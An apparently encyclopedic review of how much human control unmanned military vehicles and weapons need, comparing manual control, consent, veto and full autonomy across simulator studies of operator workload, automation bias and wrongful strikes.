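# Human intervention levels and the performance of unmanned military systems

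## Degrees of human control and measures of performance

Unmanned military systems are aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and weapons that carry no crew. Operators at a control station still plan the mission, watch its progress and usually authorise any use of force. A large unmanned aircraft needs a lot of staff. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that the American Predator had a crew of three controlling it and a support staff many times larger. Armed forces would like one person to look after several vehicles instead. They also want systems that keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. Both aims involve moving work from people to software, but how much of the work to move, and which parts, is still an open question.

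In the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018), the engineer M. L. Cummings distinguishes manual control, in which an operator works directly on the task, from supervisory control, in which a computer sits between the operator and the task. The supervisor sets goals and steps in at intervals while automation does the continuous work. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (2010), Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini list the supervisor's jobs as planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the outcome.

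### One machine, several levels of automation

A single number can't describe how autonomous a drone is, because a drone does several things at once and software can have a different share in each. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) describe the work as nested control loops in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next loop is navigation, which involves reaching waypoints on time and staying out of threat areas. The outermost loop is the mission, which involves reading the sensors and deciding how to respond to what they show. The outer loops depend on the inner ones, so an operator who has to fly the aircraft by hand has little attention left for the mission.

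Cummings and her co-authors compared experiments in which one person controlled one or more vehicles. They found that every research team had automated the innermost control loop, though most did not mention it. Navigation ranged from fully manual to fully automatic, so two teams could both call their vehicles "autonomous" while giving the operator quite different jobs.

An armed drone's mission involves several functions, including searching, identifying targets and releasing weapons. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone might search and classify without help but leave weapon release entirely to a person. Olson and Wuennenberg, in *Autonomy Based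 Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, describe an aircraft that reports its own position automatically but relies on its operator to avoid collisions, because the designers do not trust its alarms. The mix can also change during a flight, so a level of automation applies to a particular function at a particular stage of the mission.

### From manual control to full autonomy

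The usual scale for measuring human control of any one function comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The scale's ten levels fall into a few practical groups.

| Level | What the computer does | Name for the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Manual control |
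| 2–4 | Offers every option, a few options or one | Decision support |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Management by consent |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in time | Management by exception |
| 7–10 | Decides and acts; what it tells the person shrinks from a full report to nothing | Full autonomy |

Cummings and colleagues use "management by consent" for levels 4 and 5, whereas Mitchell and colleagues use it only for level 5.

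Suppose a surveillance drone is patrolling a road on autopilot when a vehicle pulls out from under some trees. Either the operator or the software must decide whether the drone should follow it. Under manual control, the operator has to spot the vehicle on the video feed, judge whether it matters and steer the drone after it. An operator who is looking at another screen will miss the vehicle.

Under management by consent, the software of a drone patrolling a road detects a vehicle, draws a box around it and proposes a new route to follow it. The drone stays on patrol until the operator approves. Under management by exception, the operator sees the same proposal with a countdown of, for example, thirty seconds, and the drone follows the vehicle when the countdown ends unless the operator has objected. A fully autonomous drone follows the vehicle without giving the operator a chance to approve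 or object first. Its operator may learn of the change from a message or by noticing that the drone is no longer over the road.

The last three cases could use identical software, including the detector and the route planner, but they differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. If the operator is busy or distracted, a system that requires consent does not act and misses opportunities. Under exception, the system acts anyway, even when it has made a mistake.

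If a surveillance drone mistakenly follows a farm lorry for ten minutes, it wastes fuel, but the operator can call it back. Olson and Wuennenberg define management by exception broadly enough to include intervening after the machine has begun to act, which suits a turn or a climb. But an operator cannot call back a bomb, so a veto over weapon release is useful only if the operator can use it before the weapon leaves the aircraft.

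### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate uses only three terms. A person is in the loop if the machine needs their approval for each action, on the loop if they can stop an action, and out of the loop if they have no part in it. A person is in the loop under manual control and consent, on the loop under exception, and out of the loop under full autonomy.

Governments and campaigners do not always use the terms this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a guide to American policy, equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected. This includes fire-and-forget missiles, even though they guide themselves after launch. By a stricter standard, Human Rights Watch (2012), in *Losing Humanity*, counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it considered their human supervision too limited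 to matter. A weapon that gives its supervisor only two seconds to veto an attack would presumably count as fully autonomous by that standard.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, wants the US military to drop the terms altogether, noting that a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The US Air Force's planned robot wingmen, which are to take general directions from a pilot in a nearby crewed aircraft, raise the same ambiguity. That pilot might be considered on the loop, though Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of it.

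DiNapoli's other complaint, that the terms set no standard for the quality of human involvement, seems more serious.

*Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read "DiNapoli's other complaint is more serious: the terms set no standard for the quality of human involvement."*

The term "in the loop" covers both an operator who approves every proposal without looking and one who studies each image for a minute. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that can differ between functions of the same weapon.

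### What counts as good performance

Mission output is the useful work a system does, such as finding or destroying targets. Time is also a measure of performance, and when an operator controls several vehicles, they spend much of it waiting. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of waiting: while the operator works on the vehicle's problem, while the operator is helping another vehicle, and while the operator has not noticed that the vehicle needs help.

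Errors are harder to count because they differ so much in gravity. Missing a target and destroying a friendly vehicle are both errors, and a plain error rate weights them equally. The usual remedy is a score with penalties. In the simulator that Mitchell and colleagues built, operators gained 45 points on average for destroying a correct target and lost 45 for destroying one they had orders to spare. One wrongful strike therefore cancelled out one correct strike, a balance that a commander would probably not accept if the wrongful strike hit friendly troops.

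An invented example shows how much hangs on the penalty. Suppose the same armed drones face 100 enemy vehicles under each of two arrangements.

| | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles destroyed | 70 | 82 |
| Friendly vehicles destroyed | 1 | 4 |
| Score if a friendly loss cancels 1 success | 69 | 78 |
| Score if a friendly loss cancels 10 successes | 60 | 42 |

Management by exception produces more successes than management by consent, but also more grave errors. If each friendly loss cancels *w* successes, consent scores 70 − *w* and exception scores 82 − 4*w*, which are equal at *w* = 4. Consent is therefore preferable if a friendly loss is worse than four missed enemy vehicles, but no experiment can determine how to weigh the two. Grave errors are also rare, so the evidence about them is usually thin, and a difference between one and four could easily be due to chance.

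Other measures concern the operator. Workload is the job's demand on the operator, which researchers estimate from operators' own ratings or from how quickly they respond to an extra task. People tend to perform best under a moderate workload, so too little can be as bad as too much. Utilisation, which Cummings and Mitchell (2008) also call percent busy time in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, is the share of mission time an operator spends on tasks. An operator who is busy for 14 minutes of a 20-minute mission has a utilisation of 70%, roughly the ceiling that earlier research suggested. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings use utilisation as a stand-in for workload in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. It is only a rough measure of workload, because a minute of routine clicking counts the same as a minute of hard thought.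 Utilisation also helps in estimating fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle before performance falls.

Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mitchell and colleagues tested it by asking operators questions during the mission, such as how many targets would come due in the next five minutes. They also scored it from behaviour, including how many targets operators missed through inattention. A weakness of the second method is that missed targets also lower the mission score, so some agreement between awareness and performance is built in.

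### Two opposite errors with machine advice

A person who makes decisions with a machine's advice can rely on the machine too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or trusting it less than equally good human advice.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
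|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct decision |

Automation bias can be common even where the automation helps overall. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Manzey and others in which people supervised a simulated system with a fault-diagnosis aid that was occasionally wrong. The aid improved performance, but about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Cummings and colleagues expect automation bias to be worse under management by exception. They also note the reverse, where people stop using automation after it has proved unreliable.

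Telling operators to be more sceptical does not necessarily help. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, an operator who follows them all makes 10 errors. One who rejects 20 at random will, on average, reject 18 good recommendations and still follow 8 bad ones, making 26 errors. Scepticism helps if the operator can tell good recommendations from bad, or if following a bad one is much worse than rejecting a good one (in this example, more than nine times as bad).

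### Why a person can help or harm

The case for human control rests on people's judgement and their knowledge of context. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, written for a NATO research group, argued that computers could process surveillance data without understanding its meaning or appreciating the effects of lethal force. They also warned that decision aids are brittle, because designers fix the rules in advance and war produces situations they did not foresee. They were assessing the software of 2006, and later systems rely less on fixed rules. But an operator may still know things that no sensor shows, such as that refugees began using a road that morning.

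Adding a person also adds delay, because signals take time to travel. The operator may see the scene only through a narrow camera view, which Draper and colleagues compare to a keyhole. Operators can also be overloaded. Mitchell and colleagues attribute a Predator accident in Bosnia in 1999 to the extra work that icing created for the crew, and think automatic flight control could have prevented it. Olson and Wuennenberg observe that in collision avoidance, an emergency may not leave enough time for the operator to consent. A veto can demand even more of the operator, who must work out what the machine is doing, and why, before deciding whether to stop it.

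A drone that needs approval to strike can keep flying and searching when jamming cuts its radio link, but it cannot attack. Under management by exception, the operator can no longer veto an attack once the link is lost, so designers have to decide beforehand whether the drone may attack anyway. If it may, it becomes fully autonomous while nobody can see what it is doing.

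## Manual control, consent and veto compared in simulator experiments

Simulators let researchers run the same mission at several levels of automation without an operator's mistakes harming anyone. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe an experiment at MIT in which one person supervised four strike drones. Mitchell and colleagues reported the same experiment in more detail.

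### One operator and four strike drones

Operators had 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. For each target, a drone had ten seconds to arm its weapon and another twenty to fire. Software flew the drones along planned routes in every version of the experiment, so even "manual" operators did not steer. The versions differed in how much help operators got with the schedule and the weapons.

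| Version | Level on the ten-level scale | What the operator had |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of targets and times |
| Passive | 2 | The same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for relieving them |
| Super-active | 6 | The timeline, with software that armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

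The super-active version is management by exception. In the other three, operators armed and fired every weapon themselves, so no version had software that proposed a shot and waited for approval. Mitchell and colleagues left out this arrangement, level 5, because they considered it similar to level 6, although the two differ when a busy operator does not respond.

Twelve people took part, three for each version. Nine were air force officers or officer trainees, and none had operated a military drone. Each person ran one session with 7 unexpected events and another with 13. An event might be a new target, a new threat area or a fault that forced a drone to return to base. In the busier session, two or three events sometimes occurred within a minute of each other.

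Performance scores ran from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 734. They were clearly lower in the busier session (p = 0.001). The effect of automation was less certain (p = 0.076, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about 8 times in 100). In the quieter session, scores did not differ significantly between the four versions. In the busier one, super-active operators, who used management by exception, had the best scores, but their lead was significant only over active operators, not over manual or passive ones.

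The super-active version's advantage was clearer in how long drones waited for attention. Operators' failure to notice a problem caused 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. In a typical case, a drone circled over a target because its operator had forgotten to arm and fire. Software that fires on schedule removes this kind of delay. Total waiting time was significantly shorter in the super-active version than in the manual one, with weaker evidence of an advantage over the other two.

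Super-active operators also seemed to understand the current situation better, probably because they had fewer tasks and more time to look at the map, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. The two accounts of the experiment differ on which data produced these findings. Mitchell and colleagues discarded the answers operators gave to questions during the mission, because the answers did not match observers' ratings, and used the ratings instead. Cummings and Mitchell report the same statistical results but attribute them to the operators' answers.

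Super-active operators answered chat messages no faster than manual operators, so automatic firing did not free up their attention. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that operators had to work harder to keep track of strikes they no longer carried out themselves.

### Why the suggestions did not help

The active version had the worst scores in the busier session, although Mitchell and colleagues had expected it to do well because earlier research favoured software that collaborates with its operator. This version identified upcoming periods when several drones would need attention at once, highlighted them by dimming the rest of the timeline, and suggested a remedy, such as striking one of the targets later.

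Operators had to request a delay to reschedule a strike. Requests made 15 minutes ahead almost always succeeded, while those made at the deadline always failed. Operators at the active level made the most requests, and they often kept asking about one target until the last moment while other drones waited. They also tended to forget that delaying one strike would make the drone late for its next targets. Similarly, the software's suggestions resolved one conflict at a time and could create another later in the mission.

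The display also emphasized a busy period 15 minutes away as much as one five minutes away, though the more distant predictions were much less reliable. Operators knew this, but under pressure they treated the predictions as equally likely. They tried to perfect the whole schedule and neglected the drones that needed help immediately. Manual operators could not easily see distant conflicts in their table of times, so they dealt with whatever came next, and their scores were about average.

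Cummings and Mitchell treat the active version as a form of management by consent and contrast its failure with earlier findings in favour of consent. That comparison seems too broad, because the software gave advice about scheduling and operators still had to do all the arming and firing. Mitchell and colleagues also caution that the result may be specific to this design, which did not limit how many busy periods it could highlight or indicate uncertainty. The experiment shows that poorly displayed advice can be worse than none, but it provides little evidence about asking operators to approve a strike.

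### Strikes on cancelled targets

During each session, chat messages with a sound alert removed some targets from the orders. Operators who missed a message, or did not act on it in time, could destroy a target they had orders to spare. The summary of Mitchell and colleagues calls these targets "friendly", but in the simulation headquarters had simply cancelled them.

Super-active operators made more of these wrongful strikes than passive or active operators. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that automation bias may explain this, since operators seemed content to let the software fire without checking its targets against the latest orders. But manual operators, who had no automatic firing to rely on, made the most wrongful strikes. Mitchell and colleagues think that manual operators coped with a heavy workload by scanning their displays in a fixed routine, which became so automatic that they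 fired without thinking. If so, requiring a person to fire every shot does not guarantee that the person thinks about it first.

Super-active operators also used the veto box for only 5 of the 13 arming or firing actions they correctly cancelled. For the other 8, they removed the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. This suggests that an operator who understands the plan may prevent a bad strike before the countdown begins.

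All of these comparisons rest on very few events. Operators made eight wrongful strikes in total, seven of them in the busier session, and the differences between versions were nowhere near significant (p = 0.878). Each operator had nominally five chances to make the error, which gives about 15 chances per version. A standard formula shows how far short this falls. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% threshold, the number of chances needed in each group is roughly

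7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The experiment would have needed about 200 opportunities for error per version to reliably detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%, even if every opportunity were independent.

Cummings and Mitchell concluded that management by exception might be unsuitable for releasing weapons but acceptable for reconnaissance. This is a reasonable judgement about how serious mistakes would be in each task, but their counts of wrongful strikes do not establish it. Mitchell and colleagues thought the passive version, which had a good display and no automatic firing or advice, offered the best balance of benefits and drawbacks because it performed at least moderately well on every measure.

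### Consent and correction in a surveillance task

A larger experiment came closer to testing consent directly. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) asked people to supervise four surveillance drones searching for soldiers along several roads. Participants had to classify each target as friendly, neutral or enemy, then choose a road without enemies for a convoy. The analysis covered 41 people, just over half of whom had no experience with drones. Each person flew a five-minute mission at every level of automation, so differences between people could not explain differences between levels.

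The drones flew themselves and photographed possible targets in all four conditions. Under manual control, the participant classified each photograph. In the advice condition, the software suggested a classification, but the participant had to enter one. Under consent, the software filled in its answer and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the condition that Rebensky and colleagues called "veto", the software recorded its answer immediately and the participant could correct it afterwards. This arrangement is level 7 on the scale, beyond management by exception, and is suitable for labelling a map but not for using a weapon.

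| | Manual | Advice | Consent | "Veto" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong roads chosen, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Target accuracy, workload and stress were all significantly better under consent and veto than under manual control and advice. The gain in accuracy amounted to about one extra target per mission. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of the three measures.

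The software missed 2 of 26 targets and mislabelled 2 of the 24 it found, so on its own it would have identified 22 correctly, or about 85%. If the scores in the table count all 26 targets, participants under manual control and advice did no better than the software would have alone, while those under consent and veto did slightly better by correcting some of its mistakes or finding targets it had missed.

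The person made the final decision under both advice and consent. The only difference was that consent spared them from entering an answer the software already had. This small change accounted for nearly all the improvement, so the benefit seems to have come from less clerical work, which left more time to check the drones. A designer might therefore get much of the benefit of automation while leaving every decision to a person.

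Participants left the most mislabelled targets uncorrected under veto and found the fewest targets that the drones had missed. The average scores do not show this weakness, which Rebensky and colleagues attribute to complacency. They recommend consent for identifying targets. Participants also chose the wrong road twice under veto and once under consent, but these counts are too small to support a conclusion.

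Participants' ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the levels. Rebensky and colleagues also treated the number of photographs that people took themselves as a sign of distrust in the drones. People took the most under advice and consent, but the overall test of trust narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). They might also have taken more photographs because they had more time to look around. The researchers had excluded six people with extreme trust scores or unusually many photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about operators who trust software far too much or too little.

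### A veto that nobody needed

Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, compared consent and exception directly and found no significant difference. The participants were 24 university students training as pilots or air traffic controllers, or studying human factors. They supervised a simulated drone whose software marked threatening vehicles in aerial images and was right 80% of the time. Under consent, the software waited for the student to accept or reject each image. Under exception, it processed the image after 15 seconds unless the student acted first or pressed a button for more time.

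| | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Images judged correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time per image | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Workload score | 37.8 | 38.6 |
| Self-rated situation awareness, out of 5 | 4.15 | 4.19 |

The results were nearly identical because students answered long before the 15 seconds were up. No student let the software process an image more than once, so the job was in practice the same both times. Reynolds notes that most images were obvious at a glance and that a few were impossible to judge however long one looked. A $100 prize for the best performer also encouraged quick responses.

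The result is therefore weak evidence that consent and exception are equivalent, although it does show that the choice between them hardly matters when operators have time to deal with everything. If ten images arrived at once instead, a student who took 3.7 seconds per image would finish about four before the countdown ended. The other six would wait under consent, but under exception the software would process them and, at 80% accuracy, get about five right and one wrong.

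### Quick decisions and weaker awareness

Automation can also change what operators remember about a decision. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, tested this with ten military helicopter pilots, who averaged almost 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot flew transport missions in a simulator with three drones that scouted ahead. Ground units sometimes asked to borrow a drone, and the pilot had to fit the request into the mission plan.

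Depending on the condition, pilots handled these requests by working out a new plan by hand, choosing from several plans the software generated, or considering the single plan the software rated best. In all three conditions the plan changed only if the pilot decided to change it. The experiment therefore compared forms of decision support and consent, and did not test management by exception, in which the software acts unless the pilot vetoes it.

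Pilots took an average of 25 seconds to process a request by hand, 18 seconds when offered several plans and 17 seconds when offered one. Workload ratings were lowest with one plan and highest with several. Pilots offered several plans often switched between them and had to work out the effects of each one on the map.

At an unannounced moment in each mission, the simulation stopped and the pilot marked the drones' positions on an empty map. The errors were about 25% larger after a single proposal than after planning by hand. Pilots also drew larger areas of uncertainty around their marks, which suggests they knew their awareness had suffered. Roth and Schulte think pilots remember a plan better if they worked through the reasons for it. A pilot who merely confirms a good plan may be less ready to fix it when something goes wrong.

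These results were not statistically significant, so they are better treated as a hypothesis. The speed gain may also be partly due to the screen layout, because the buttons for planning by hand were far apart, while the software's plans appeared in one compact window. A faster response is an improvement only if the plan is at least as good, and response times do not measure plan quality.

### People who intervened unnecessarily

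An operator can also make a machine perform worse when it would have acted correctly on its own. Andersson and Othman (2026) studied this in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Thirty-three people watched simulated videos of an unmanned ground vehicle carrying supplies, with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. In one version the vehicle made all its own decisions, and in the other it stopped at possible obstacles and asked the participant whether to continue or hand over control.

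The path was clear at every stop the researchers analysed, but at half of them the drone's earlier picture showed a truck or fallen logs in the way. Each participant faced four stops of each kind. Participants took over at 31.8% of the stops with a conflicting picture (42 of 132) and 7.6% of the others (10 of 132). Conflicting pictures did not make them significantly slower to decide.

None of these take-overs was necessary. But caution is understandable when one camera shows a truck in the road, and an unnecessary take-over may cause only a short delay. The experiment did not measure that delay, because the videos ended as soon as participants had decided. The analysis also excluded stops with a real obstacle, so it cannot show how often people would have prevented a collision. It does show that the quality of a person's approval depends on the information they have, which extra data from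 a drone can make worse if it is out of date.

Participants rated their sense of responsibility at 3.9 out of 7 when the vehicle prompted them to decide, compared with 2.9 when it drove alone. They did not report a higher mental workload. Andersson and Othman did not compare mission performance between the two versions, because participants made no decisions in the fully autonomous one.

### What happens when the software is often wrong

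People often expect more automation to help while the software works and hurt when it fails. A good way to test this is to vary how often the software is wrong. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reviews research for the US Army, including two projects on ground robots that did this.

In one experiment at the University of Central Florida, participants supervised small robots in a scale model of an Iraqi city. The robots had to stop for potentially important objects, identify them and choose a response under the rules of engagement. Operators who controlled everything by hand correctly detected objects and stopped 37% of the time. An automated system whose later decisions operators could override did so 67% of the time. A mixed system, in which software detected the objects and people identified them, scored 58% on detection.

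The mixed arrangement outperformed the other two at the later steps, except when the operator's workload was high. But Barnes and colleagues report that choosing the response was best left to the software, and that overriding it could be counterproductive. Software helped to notice an object in time, while people were better at recognising what it was. The best level of automation therefore differed between functions of the same robot.

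The second Florida experiment compared consent, exception and full autonomy as pedestrians crossed a robot's path. The software chose the right response either 60% or 90% of the time. Overall, operators did significantly better under exception than under consent or full autonomy. Under exception, they overrode many of the software's bad choices when it was unreliable and mostly left it alone when it was reliable, so they lost little accuracy there compared with full autonomy. Under consent, they were more likely to replace a correct choice with a wrong one.

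Exception worked well even with software that was wrong 40% of the time, although it gave people less to do than consent. More automation therefore does not always hurt performance when the software fails. Full autonomy did suffer at low reliability, because nobody could correct the software. Supervisors may also be more likely to overlook mistakes when they are rare. An operator who sees a mistake in 40% of cases has good reason to keep checking, whereas the participants in the experiment by Rebensky and colleagues saw only two wrong labels per mission.

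A third project tested software called RoboLeader, which directed four robots to trap a moving vehicle. The software succeeded 86% of the time on its own, and 96% of the time when a person chose where the robots should end up and it worked out how to get them there. The difference was not significant, but it is another sign that dividing a task sensibly between a person and software may be more useful than choosing one level of automation for all of it.

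### Why the experiments disagree

Cummings and Mitchell describe an earlier study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in which people supervised up to four simulated drones. They report that consent gave better performance and situation awareness than manual control, with mixed results for exception. Cummings and Mitchell say a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and others found no difference, but Reynolds says it found that exception led to a higher workload and poorer performance than consent. Under either account, the results differ from those of the Florida experiment with pedestrians, in which exception did best.

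Part of the problem is that researchers use the same names for different arrangements.

| Experiment | People | Accuracy of the software | Operator's chance to intervene | Exception compared with consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12, with 3 per version | Fired on schedule, but did not act on cancelled orders | 30 seconds before firing | Not tested; better than scheduling advice when busy |
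| Rebensky and colleagues | 41 | About 92% for finding targets and for labelling them | Correction after the software had acted | No significant difference |
| Reynolds | 24 | 80% | 15 seconds before the software acted | No significant difference |
| Florida pedestrian study, in Barnes and colleagues | Not given in the review | 60% or 90% | Override of the software's choice | Exception better |

The meaning of "manual control" varies between experiments as much as the meaning of "veto" does. Manual operators at MIT fired weapons but did not fly, while those in the surveillance experiment had software to find most of their targets. Cummings and Mitchell criticise the experiments by Ruff and others for assigning one level of automation to flying, navigation and the mission together, which makes it hard to tell which of the three produced the effect.

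A simple model shows why the task and the software's accuracy matter even when researchers agree on the names of the control levels. Suppose software proposes a series of actions, of which a share *r* are right. The operator has time to review a share *c* of them, and judges those equally well under consent and exception. The two arrangements then differ only in the unreviewed share, 1 − *c*, where the software does nothing under consent but acts under exception, with probability *r* of being right.

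If each wrong action cancels the value of *w* right ones, exception changes the score, per proposal, by

(1 − *c*) × [*r* − *w*(1 − *r*)].

When the operator can review everything, *c* is 1 and the difference is zero. The students who needed less than four seconds per image were close to this case. When the operator is overloaded, exception is better if *w* is less than *r*/(1 − *r*). If the software is right 90% of the time, consent is better only when a wrong action is more than nine times as bad as a missed opportunity. If the software is right 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 1.5 times.

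The model's assumption that people judge equally well under both arrangements is doubtful, and the experiments suggest that judgment can be worse under either one. Under consent, participants in the pedestrian study replaced good choices with bad ones. In the surveillance experiment, participants who could only correct the software afterwards overlooked more of its mistakes. These habits may depend on how often the software errs, how easy its errors are to see and whether the operator has something else to do. Striking the wrong target also has a far higher *w* than mislabelling a soldier on a map, so an arrangement that works well for surveillance may suit an attack poorly.

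Small samples make it harder to separate these explanations from chance. Experiments with three people per version, as at MIT, or ten pilots, as in a helicopter simulator, can reveal only large effects, and one unusually good or bad operator can shift an average. Testing the same people at every level helps, as Rebensky and colleagues did, but their missions lasted five minutes, which left little time to become bored or complacent. Most of the participants in these experiments were also novices. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that their results could change considerably with better-trained operators, particularly the long delays caused by people not noticing a problem.

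## What human guidance added to an automated planner

An operator who has to approve a machine's plans can usually change them too, which may make them better or worse. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect in a simulator at MIT. One person supervised a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned helicopter, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to search an area for moving targets, track those they found and destroy the hostile ones. Their planning software, OPS-USERS, could do most of this with little help, so the researchers could compare operators who adjusted its plans with one who accepted them all.

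### How the vehicles shared out tasks

Each vehicle carried its own planning software, so no central computer had to decide which vehicle did what. Instead, the vehicles held a kind of auction, using a method that Choi, Brunet and How (2009) had developed in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. It works in four steps:

1. Each vehicle selects the set of tasks that would add most to the score of its own plan.
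2. It bids for each of those tasks. The bid is the amount by which the task would raise the plan's score.
3. Neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, and the highest bidder keeps the task.
4. Vehicles that have lost a task choose again, and the rounds continue until no two vehicles hold the same one.

A vehicle's bid for an extra task *j* is S(P with *j*) − S(P), where S(P) is the score of its plan P. Suppose a newly found lorry needs tracking. The helicopter would have to cross the whole map to reach it, so the task would raise its plan's score only from 50 to 58, and it bids 8. The fixed-wing drone will pass nearby anyway, so the task would raise its plan's score from 40 to 55, and it bids 15 and wins. To settle the auction, the helicopter needs the drone's bid but not the drone's position or route.

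The auction always ends without conflicts as long as messages can travel between all the vehicles. Four vehicles could divide ten tasks in less than a second. They could swap tasks later without asking the operator, and carry on with the last approved plan if they lost contact with the control station.

If a vehicle had time to spare before its next task, it could search for new targets first. Otherwise, it took the fastest route there. To decide where to search, the software divided the map into cells and gave each a probability *p* of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle's sensor covered a fraction *f* of a cell, the probability fell to *p*(1 − *f*). For example, a probability of 20% would fall to 5% after the sensor had covered three-quarters of the cell. The software then spread some of the probability between neighbouring cells, because the targets could move.

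The search planner's main weakness was that it compared routes only over the next four waypoints, so a vehicle could spend its time on nearby cells and neglect a more promising area on the other side of the map. Looking further ahead takes much more computation. If a vehicle could leave each waypoint in any of eight directions, it would have 4,096 possible routes over four waypoints and almost 17 million over eight.

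### The operator's part

When a vehicle found a target, the operator labelled it hostile, friendly or unknown and gave it a priority. The operator also approved every weapon launch and answered chat messages from a simulated command centre. An operator who thought part of the map needed more searching could click there to create a search task, which then entered the auction. Operators did not steer the vehicles or assign tasks to particular ones.

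The operator also had to approve the list of tasks in each new plan before the software passed it to the vehicles. A flashing green button and a sound signaled that a plan was ready. Pressing the button opened a screen that compared the current and proposed plans by the area they would search and the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they included. The operator could accept the new plan, keep the old one, or drag in a task that the software had left out and see how the plan would change. If there was too little time or fuel for the extra task, or if it conflicted with more important ones, the software returned it to the list of tasks left out.

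Cummings and colleagues call this a "human-on-the-loop" experiment, but the operator had to approve every plan and every shot, and so was in the loop. Refuelling, route planning and swaps between vehicles needed no approval.

### Nine consenters and one obedient operator

After about half an hour of training, each of the 31 participants completed three ten-minute sessions, with prompts to review a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds (about 20, 13 or 5 prompts per session). The software could usually produce a new plan every ten seconds, but the researchers held plans back to keep the intervals regular.

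Only nine participants consistently reviewed plans when prompted. The researchers called them consenters, although they did not accept everything they saw and changed about 30% of the plans. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. Cummings and colleagues left these 22 out of the comparison because the consenters had performed significantly better. (Video-game experience and attitudes to drones partly explain who became a consenter.)

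For comparison, one person played a "perfectly obedient" operator in 27 sessions, nine at each interval. The operator opened every plan when prompted, accepted it unchanged, usually in less than half a second, and never created a search task on their own initiative. These sessions therefore approximate what the planner could do alone, except that a person still had to identify targets and approve launches.

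Unlike the obedient operator, consenters both changed plans and created search tasks. Cummings and colleagues emphasise the changes to plans when they explain the results, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Why search improved and tracking did not

| Measure | Consenters compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no significant difference with prompts every 120 seconds |
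| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
| Time that targets stayed tracked | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets neutralised | No measurable difference |

An operator can see the whole map and notice a large area that no vehicle has visited. By creating a search task there, the operator sends a vehicle somewhere that a planner that looks only four waypoints ahead might not reach for a long time. The software still works out the route.

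Clare's later study, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), supports this explanation. It analysed 60 missions on the same system and compared those that covered the most ground with those that covered the least. Operators in the best missions created more search tasks and reviewed plans more often, but spent less time on each review. These correlations do not prove that the extra search tasks caused the better coverage, but they are consistent with a short-sighted planner.

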